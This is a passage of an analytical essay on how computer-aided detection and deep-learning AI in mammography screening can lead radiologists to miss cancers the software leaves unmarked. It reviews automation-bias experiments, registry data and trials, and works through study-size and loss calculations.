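| 0.60 (lower limit) | 4.12 | 80.5% | −6.8 points |
| 0.81 (estimate) | 5.57 | 84.8% | −2.5 points |
| 1.10 (upper limit) | 7.56 | 88.3% | +1.0 point |

The result is consistent with no loss, with the fall of 1.8 points calculated above, and with a fall of more than 5 points. If a quarter of the cancers were unprompted and the prompts on the others did not help, even an omission loss of 27 points would be just inside the interval.

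If a quarter of cancers were unprompted and the true omission loss was 7 points, a study this precise had about a one in six chance of finding a statistically significant drop. If the loss was 21 points, the chance was about three in four. Both figures assume that the prompts brought no gain. Any gain would have hidden part of the loss.

A loss could also show up in interval cancers, since some of the cancers that readers miss will cause symptoms within the year. There were 0.76 interval cancers per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 0.62 without it. After adjustment, the odds were 14% higher with CAD, which would mean about 0.09 more per 1,000. This matches the prediction from a 7-point loss, probably by coincidence, because the confidence interval runs from 0.08 fewer to 0.31 more and many of the predicted misses would not have been diagnosed within a year.

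The 2011 analysis narrows the range somewhat. Its odds ratio for sensitivity was 1.06, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.33. If sensitivity without CAD was about 85%, the lower limit means that CAD reduced it by at most about 2.4 points. If CAD left a quarter of cancers unmarked, a 7-point loss in detecting them still fits within that limit, but a 21-point loss fits only if prompts raised detection of the other cancers by at least 4 points. Neither Taplin's experiment nor the British trial's recalls showed a gain that large. The true effect could be larger in either direction, though, if some radiologists at facilities with CAD did not always use it.

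The registries were much better suited to testing for the benefit that CAD's supporters expected than for a loss this small. According to the 2015 analysis, the most optimistic view was that CAD would find 20% more cancers, or about one more per 1,000 women. The analysis found the same detection rate with and without CAD, and its confidence interval allowed for at most about 0.6 more per 1,000, which rules out a gain that large. A loss of 0.09 per 1,000 is less than a tenth of that gain, so the same data may be far too imprecise to detect it.

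### How large a study would have to be

Suppose one group of radiologists reads with CAD and another reads without it, while the software also runs on the second group's mammograms with its prompts hidden. Researchers could then compare only the unprompted cancers. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the number needed in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

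p₁ is the share of unprompted cancers that readers recall without CAD, and p₂ is the share they recall with it. If p₁ is 37% and p₂ is 30%, which are close to Taplin's figures, n is about 710.

| Way of detecting a 7-point omission loss | Cancers needed | Screens needed to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| One reader reads each cancer both ways | 370 unprompted cancers | 0.3 million |
| Separate groups, prompts recorded in both | 710 unprompted cancers in each | 1.1 million |
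| Separate groups, prompts not recorded | 6,000 cancers of all kinds in each | 2.4 million |

The first row assumes that readers change their minds about unprompted cancers in about 23% of pairs of readings, as they did in the British trial, and that each pair involves a different cancer. The numbers of screens are based on five in 1,000 women having cancer and a quarter of those cancers being unprompted. All three designs would need more screens in practice, because results for cancers read by the same radiologist are not independent.

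The 2015 analysis used the third design, with 2,520 cancers in one group and 639 in the other. If prompts raised detection of the cancers they marked by 2.3 points, that gain would cancel a 7-point loss on unmarked cancers, and no comparison of overall sensitivity could reveal the loss, however many mammograms it included. Recording where CAD placed its prompts would help such a study more than adding mammograms.

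### Whether readers behave the same way in a test

Most of the estimates come from readers who knew their decisions would not affect a patient. Findings differ on whether readers perform better in a test or in the clinic. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already read at work, mixed with others that were new to them. On average, they had done significantly better in the clinic and had differed less from one another.

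Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, had ten Australian readers reread 200 of their own cases each. Their test decisions agreed with their clinical ones at 0.72 to 0.73 when they could see earlier mammograms and at 0.69 when they could not, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Another five readers took the same test twice, and their two sets of decisions agreed at only 0.77, so most of the disagreement between test and clinical decisions was ordinary variation from one reading to the next.

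Soh and colleagues' readers also tended to find more of the cancers in the test than they had in the clinic, though the difference in sensitivity was not significant. This may be because the team included cancers that the reader had missed in the clinic and a colleague had caught, and the reader was likely to find some of these on a second attempt. They made up half the cancers in five of the ten sets, and the other five sets had fewer of them.

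Larger comparisons suggest that readers who do well on tests also tend to do well in real screening. British readers regularly take a test called PERFORMS. In *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data*, Chen, James and colleagues (2019) compared 447 readers' scores with three years of their screening results. Readers with high sensitivity in real screening scored significantly higher on the test than those with low sensitivity and low specificity. In *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, the test sensitivity of 41 readers correlated at 0.69 with the change in their real detection rates around the time they began taking such tests.

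These studies tested readers' general performance, not how they respond to a missing prompt. If readers do slightly better or worse in a test than in practice, whether or not they use CAD, most of that difference cancels when their results with CAD are subtracted from their results without it. The estimated omission loss would be wrong only if the test setting changed how much readers rely on CAD.

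The loss may be larger in screening than in the tests if readers trust a blank display more when cancer is rare, and Gilbert and colleagues' study provides weak evidence that they do. Only about 3% of the women in their set had a cancer, even counting those diagnosed years later, and the team had trained readers on sets in which cancers became steadily rarer. The readers recalled 7% of the healthy women whose mammograms had a prompt but fewer than 2% of those with none, a ratio of more than four to one. In the British trial, where a third of the cases were cancers, the ratio with CAD was about two to one. But the later software in Gilbert's study may also have been better at leaving unremarkable mammograms unmarked, and the recall rate for healthy women without prompts is based on only five recalls.

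The 2,300 a year calculated above is a count of delayed diagnoses. Neither it nor the other estimates can be read as a number of deaths, because a missed cancer is usually found later. The delay may make no difference if the cancer grows slowly, but a fast-growing one may spread in that time. Alberdi and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how such losses would affect patients' lives.

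## Whether the old losses predict the effects of deep-learning systems

Newer mammography software uses deep learning, in which a neural network learns to recognize cancer from large collections of mammograms, whereas CAD mostly measured features that its programmers had chosen. Researchers usually call the newer systems AI. They disagree about whether readers will miss cancers because AI failed to mark them, as some readers probably did with CAD.

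Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, thinks the history of CAD could repeat itself. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, he argues that the way radiologists read alongside CAD contributed to its failure. If readers miss unprompted cancers because they search less carefully or take a missing prompt as reassurance, the type of program should make little difference. A more accurate program might even do more to reduce readers' chance of finding each cancer it misses, because they learn that they can rely on it.

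The argument against using the old losses to predict the effects of current systems is that the software and its uses have changed too much. Current systems miss fewer cancers and place fewer false prompts. Many also give readers a score for how suspicious a finding is. Some screening programmes use AI mainly to decide how many people should read a mammogram, or to raise an alert after a reader has passed it as normal.

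### How many misses, and how much each one costs

These arguments are mostly about different quantities: how many cancers the software fails to mark, and how much readers' detection of those cancers falls. Multiplying the two gives the number of cancers lost, as in the estimates for CAD.

The first row of this table is the central estimate for CAD, and the other two are invented. All three are based on an assumed rate of five cancers per 1,000 screens.

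| | Share unprompted | Omission loss | Cancers lost per 1,000 screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 25% | 7 points | 0.09 |
| Better software, more trust | 8% | 15 points | 0.06 |
| Better software, much more trust | 8% | 30 points | 0.12 |

In the second row, the loss on each unprompted cancer is twice as large, but the total loss is almost a third smaller. With 8% of cancers unprompted, the loss on each would have to exceed about 22 percentage points before the better software made readers miss more cancers than CAD did.

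The omission loss also has an upper limit, because the software can't cause readers to miss cancers they would have missed anyway. If readers would find only 20% of the unprompted cancers without the software, the loss can't exceed 20 percentage points. Better software might lower this limit, since the few cancers it still misses may be nearly invisible to readers too.

People can clearly see some of the cancers that AI misses, though. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025) examined 26 cancers on which an AI system and human readers had disagreed. The cancers that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that the readers missed. Since the study included only disagreements, the readers had found the cancers that the AI missed. A reader who relied on AI could miss these small cancers, which screening is meant to find.

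### What current systems miss and what they mark

ImageChecker is hard to compare with its successors because the figures depend on which cancers the researchers counted and how readily the software was set to flag a mammogram.

| Software | Cancers counted | Share prompted or flagged | Healthy women prompted or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageChecker, British trial | Screen-detected and interval cancers in a test set | about 75% | 59% to 77% |
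| ImageChecker, later version | Found at the screen | 94% | not given |
| Transpara 1.7 | Found at the screen | 87.1% | about 11% in earlier studies |
| Transpara 2.1 | Found at the screen | 93.5% | not given |
| Google's system, version 1.2 | All those found within 39 months | 54.1% | 5.7% |
| AI system tested in Japan | 127 breasts with cancer | 78.7% | 10.2% of breasts without cancer |

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from five NHS screening services. Its figure is lower than ImageChecker's partly because the follow-up lasted 39 months, which reaches past the next screen at three years. For the same reason, the first human reader had detected only 43.7% of the same cancers. The detection rate and sensitivity imply about 17 cancers per 1,000 women, far more than one round of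 screening finds. When Gilbert and colleagues included cancers found at the next screen or later, ImageChecker had prompted only 38% of them, though their follow-up was even longer, so that figure isn't directly comparable with Google's either.

The cancers most relevant to omission loss are those that readers find without any software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of Transpara, a system that scores each mammogram from 1 to 10, on Norwegian screening data. The share of screen-detected cancers that scored below 10 fell from 12.9% with the older version to 6.5% with the newer one. If readers treat any score below 10 as reassuring, the newer version puts about half as many of these cancers at risk of omission loss.

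However, the later version of ImageChecker had left only five of 85 screen-detected cancers (6%) unprompted. Old software could therefore do about as well as new software on the cancers that readers find anyway. Newer systems have improved more on false alarms. Most healthy women in the British trial's test sets had at least one prompt. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of studies from 2019 to 2022, found that about 11% of healthy women scored above the highest Transpara threshold it examined. In *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System* (2026), the system tested in Japan flagged about 10% of breasts without cancer.

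AI can still fail to mark a cancer, even when it gives the whole mammogram a high score. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) includes 18 interval cancers in American women with previous breast surgery or markers left by a biopsy. The AI tool gave eight of their screening mammograms a low score. It scored the other ten higher, but marked the cancer in only three of them and a different part of the breast in the other seven.

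### How much reassurance a low score deserves

Fewer false prompts make a missing prompt more informative. With CAD, a blank printout lowered a 10% suspicion of cancer to about 4%. The same calculation for the older Transpara version, using 12.9% of screen-detected cancers and 89% of healthy women below the top score, gives:

new odds = (10 / 90) × (12.9% / 89%) ≈ 0.016

The chance of cancer falls to under 2%, so readers would have better reason to defer to the newer software. This supports the prediction that the loss in readers' detection will be larger for each cancer the software misses.

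But that reassurance comes mainly from cancers that are fairly easy to see. In the Norwegian data, about 55% of interval cancers scored below 10 in both versions. If the lesion that worries the reader is as hard to detect as those were, the same calculation shows that a score below 10 lowers the chance of cancer only from 10% to about 6%. The newer version was hardly better at detecting these cancers, so a reader who trusts it more because of its better overall record would trust it too much in such cases.

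Many interval cancers can't contribute to an omission loss. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026) had radiologists look back at the screening images of 46 interval cancers. AI had scored 19 of the 46 between 1 and 7. The radiologists classed the images of 12 of those 19 as truly negative, even though they knew that cancer had followed. The other seven low-scoring cancers had at least a faint sign that a reader might have noticed.

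### Readers who see a wrong category

The best-known experiment on automation bias with mammography AI tested the effect of suggested ratings, not missing prompts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, whose categories run from normal to highly suspicious. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

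| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |

Nobody rated these mammograms without a suggestion, so the gap doesn't separate the harm of wrong suggestions from the help of correct ones. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% correctly on their own, for example, correct suggestions raised that by 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read, as the cancers that CAD missed were.

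Still, difficulty is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 points. Random guesses among five categories would be right 20% of the time, and the inexperienced radiologists did no better. They also followed suggestions that were too high significantly more often than the other groups. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions influence radiologists and that experience only partly protects them. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) cautions that the AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use.

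Suggesting a wrong category also puts a different kind of pressure on the reader from leaving a cancer unprompted. A category is a complete judgement, which a reader who disagrees must overrule. One that is too high may lead the reader to recall a healthy woman, and one that is too low may lead the reader to dismiss a cancer already seen. When a prompt is missing, the reader has to infer a judgement about any particular shadow, and may never look at the right spot. A missing prompt is also much harder to recognise as an error, because nearly every healthy woman's mammogram may lack one too.

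The difference between a missing prompt and a low category was clearer with early CAD than it is now. When current software gives a mammogram with cancer a score of 2 out of 10, that score is in effect a low category, and the software may also leave the cancer unmarked. The category experiments may therefore be more relevant to current software than to the CAD of the early 2000s.

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations or videos about AI could make radiologists less influenced by its suggestions. The 92 radiologists each rated both breasts of 15 women, and the suggestions were wrong for eight of the 30 breasts, four too high and four too low. Some radiologists also saw a heatmap of the suspicious areas or a list of the features behind the suggestion. Others first watched a video about AI's strengths,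 its weaknesses or both. None of these measures reduced the influence of the suggestions much. Every group saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how the radiologists would have rated the same breasts without them.

### Whether deciding first protects the reader

According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists in Pesapane's own experiment read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, and then with AI plus a heatmap, leaving at least a month between sessions. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's categories by one step.

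For half the altered cases, the radiologists saw the AI's category before deciding, and they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36%). For the other half, they decided first and then saw the category, and they abandoned a correct decision for the wrong category in 61 of 180 readings (34%). The CAD labels prohibited this behaviour, and the sequential studies of CAD could not have shown it.

Deciding before seeing the AI's result seems to have offered almost no protection, although Pesapane recommends it as the easiest protection available. But the two figures measure slightly different things. Some of the 65 readings were probably ordinary mistakes that happened to match the AI's wrong category, since unaided radiologists misrated about 14% of the unaltered cases. The 61 readings all started from a correct decision, so they are better evidence that AI changed the radiologists' minds.

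With heatmaps, both rates fell to between 17% and 18%. This conflicts with the result from Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, whose heatmaps came from a senior radiologist instead of the software. The heatmap session was also the last of three in Pesapane's study, so the radiologists had already seen the mammograms twice and may have learned to trust the AI less.

### Readers and the cancers that AI missed

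One experiment comes much closer to measuring omission loss. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with prompts from Lunit's commercial system. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed and 14 mammograms of healthy women that it had wrongly flagged.

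| Cases | Median share recalled without AI | Median share recalled with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers that AI missed | 71% | 39% | −32 points |
| 14 healthy women whom AI flagged | 79% | 61% | −18 points |

The typical reader found ten of the 14 cancers that the AI missed when reading alone, and five or six when reading with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a p-value of 0.002 for this drop. That is about the smallest value the test can give with ten readers, so probably all ten found fewer of these cancers with AI. Memory can't explain the drop, since remembering a case should have helped readers when they saw it again with AI.

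The omission loss of 32 points is much larger than the 7 points in Taplin's experiment, but missing prompts may not explain all of it. With AI, the readers also recalled fewer of the healthy women whom the software had flagged, although false prompts should have made those recalls more likely. The readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone in the second session. Because AI always came second, the design can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over the six weeks.

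The odds of recalling these healthy women fell by 58%. If a general reluctance to recall had reduced the odds for the missed cancers by the same proportion, their recall rate would have fallen from 71% to about 50%. The missing prompts would then account for only 11 of the 32 percentage points.

This correction may be too large, because Lunit's system also shows a score. It displayed every region that scored at least 10 out of 100, so many of its false prompts may have had low scores. AuntMinnie shows a healthy woman's mammogram with three prompts, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when reading alone, but only two did so with AI. Perhaps the low scores reassured them, much as a missing prompt would. If so, the readers relied on AI in both groups of women, and subtracting one change from the other understates the harm.

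The size of the loss in ordinary screening is also uncertain because readers there may trust AI more. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in this set, and the readers had little experience of such software. Those who noticed its errors may have trusted it less than they would after a year in which it rarely failed. However, readers in a clinic can look at earlier mammograms and often consult a colleague, which could reduce the loss.

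Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib attributed the missed cancers to reduced search. But a 6% fall in the fixation rate seems too small to explain a loss of almost half the detections. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

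Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, found a clearer narrowing of the search. With AI, their 12 radiologists looked at less of the breast (9.5%, compared with 11.1% without it) but spent longer on the cancers. Overall accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. The researchers reasonably called this a more efficient search. A reader who spends less time on unprompted areas will do better where the prompts are right, and the harm will be limited to the few cancers where they are wrong. An overall gain can't show how large that harm is without separate results for those cancers.

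Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers set their thresholds to miss as few cancers as possible, because readers can often dismiss false prompts. The systems would then miss fewer cancers, but readers might be more likely to overlook the ones left unmarked. In the Pittsburgh experiment of 2001, radiologists missed more unprompted lesions when there were more false prompts. Readers in Taib's study also took longer when there were more prompts, with a median of 34 seconds for four or more and 25 seconds for none.

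### Whether accuracy earns trust

The prediction that better software will produce larger losses assumes that readers respond to its accuracy, which they don't always do. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish screening study, radiologists discussed every mammogram that either a human reader or AI had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, but only 4.6% of those whom only AI had flagged. Yet 22% of the women recalled after a flag from AI alone had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a flag from one radiologist alone.

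In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) likewise found that radiologists were sceptical of AI. Four radiologists acted as second readers and could see the marks made by the first reader, which was either AI or a person. Their odds of correcting a mistaken first reading were about twice as high when it came from AI. But most of these corrections removed false alarms, and the second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that AI had correctly marked. Their final sensitivity was 85.2% after AI and 90.7% after a human first reader.

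Neither study shows that readers are sceptical when AI marks nothing. People can distrust a program's prompts and still be reassured when there are none. Readers in the British trial of CAD dismissed most prompts but recalled noticeably fewer healthy women when the printout showed none.

The effect may not be specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when the researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to AI. This supports the idea that the technology itself matters little, but it also means that a colleague who mistakenly calls a mammogram normal could lead a reader to miss a cancer in the same way.

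### When the "normal" tag is visible

The largest relevant comparison, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covered 461,818 women in routine screening at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammogram. The software came from Vara, which employed some of the paper's authors. It tagged 57% of mammograms as normal and marked another 1.5% as highly suspicious, raising an alert if a radiologist read one of these as normal.

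Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each mammogram. The software assessed every mammogram, but only radiologists using the viewer saw the result. We can therefore compare mammograms tagged normal when at least one radiologist could see the tag with those for which neither could. The rates in this table are calculated from the published counts.

| Mammograms that AI tagged normal | Tag visible | Tag hidden |
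|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The detection rate was 45% lower when the tag was visible. The radiologists found 20 cancers with the tag visible and would have found about 36 at the rate for hidden tags. The ratio of the two rates is 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.31 to 1.0, so the data are only just consistent with no difference.

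The tag probably did not lead radiologists to dismiss cancers, since that should have reduced recalls, and they recalled slightly more women. The drop came later, when doctors took biopsies from fewer of the recalled women. The tag may have influenced those decisions, or the women may have had less worrying findings to begin with. Radiologists were not randomly assigned to use the viewer, and Eisemann and colleagues report that the radiologists' reading habits led to more normal-tagged mammograms in the AI group.

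Radiologists also read these mammograms faster, taking a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 for those with neither a tag nor an alert. They may have searched less carefully, but mammograms tagged normal are presumably easier to read, and the study has no reading times for radiologists who couldn't see the tag.

Even if the tag caused the whole difference, the loss would be small. Sixteen cancers among the 260,739 women in the AI group is 0.06 per 1,000, a little below the central estimate for CAD. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated the detection rate if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal and every cancer among them had been missed. It would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with the 17.6% increase they observed.

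This is the best evidence for expecting a smaller total loss than with CAD, because the normal group contained so few detectable cancers that missing all of them would have changed little. But the calculation includes only cancers that somebody found, and it omits unprompted cancers among the roughly 42% of mammograms that the software judged neither normal nor highly suspicious.

### One reader for the low scores

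In the German study, a second radiologist, who often had not seen the tag, could still catch a cancer that the first had passed over. Other programmes use AI to remove the second reader. In MASAI, a large randomised trial in Sweden, one radiologist read mammograms that Transpara scored from 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University. Sánchez reports that the trial's approach reduced the reading workload by 44%, which implies that about 88% of mammograms had a single reader.

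A low score on a mammogram with cancer may then falsely reassure the radiologist who reads it, and it also means that no second radiologist will read the mammogram. Suppose that a radiologist would find 50% of low-scoring cancers without seeing the score and 30% after seeing it, and that two radiologists miss cancers independently.

| Who reads the mammogram (invented figures) | Cancers found |
|---|---|
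| Two readers, neither sees the score | 75% |
| Two readers, one sees the score | 65% |
| Two readers, both see the score | 51% |
| One reader who doesn't see the score | 50% |
| One reader who sees the score | 30% |

Adding a second reader who hasn't seen the score halves the omission loss, from 20 percentage points to 10. If both readers see it, the loss is 24 points. Moving from two readers without AI to one reader who sees a low score would cut detection by 45 points, of which 25 come from losing the second reader and 20 from the score. Real readers tend to miss the same cancers, so a second reader would add less than in this calculation.

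Sorting mammograms by score also makes cancer much rarer in the low-scoring group. If radiologists can detect six cancers per 1,000 women and 6.5% of these score below 10, a radiologist who reads 5,000 low-scoring mammograms a year will see about two such cancers. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe, a co-author of the T-among-Ls experiments, pointed out in an editorial that people miss more targets when targets are rarer. He was discussing the mammograms that remain after AI removes the least suspicious ones, but the effect should be stronger among the least suspicious ones themselves.

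*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), the final analysis of the MASAI trial, reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with ordinary double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The interval cancer rate with AI was therefore no worse than with double reading by the trial's standard, though better detection of other cancers could have offset poorer detection of those the AI scored low.

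### When the software or the images change

The software can also start to miss more or fewer cancers after readers have learned to trust it. When researchers installed Google's system at 12 NHS sites without letting it affect patients' care, its scores shifted so much that the researchers had to reset the threshold. A manufacturer's update or a new mammography machine could cause a similar shift in a clinic.

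Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, warns in an editorial on the study by Taib and colleagues that even experienced radiologists might overlook such a change once they are used to the software working well. If the software began to miss more cancers, readers would at first treat a missing prompt as they had when misses were rare, so both parts of the forecast would be high at once. Hall reports that Clauser wants each institution to test its software regularly on a separate set of mammograms representative of the women it screens.
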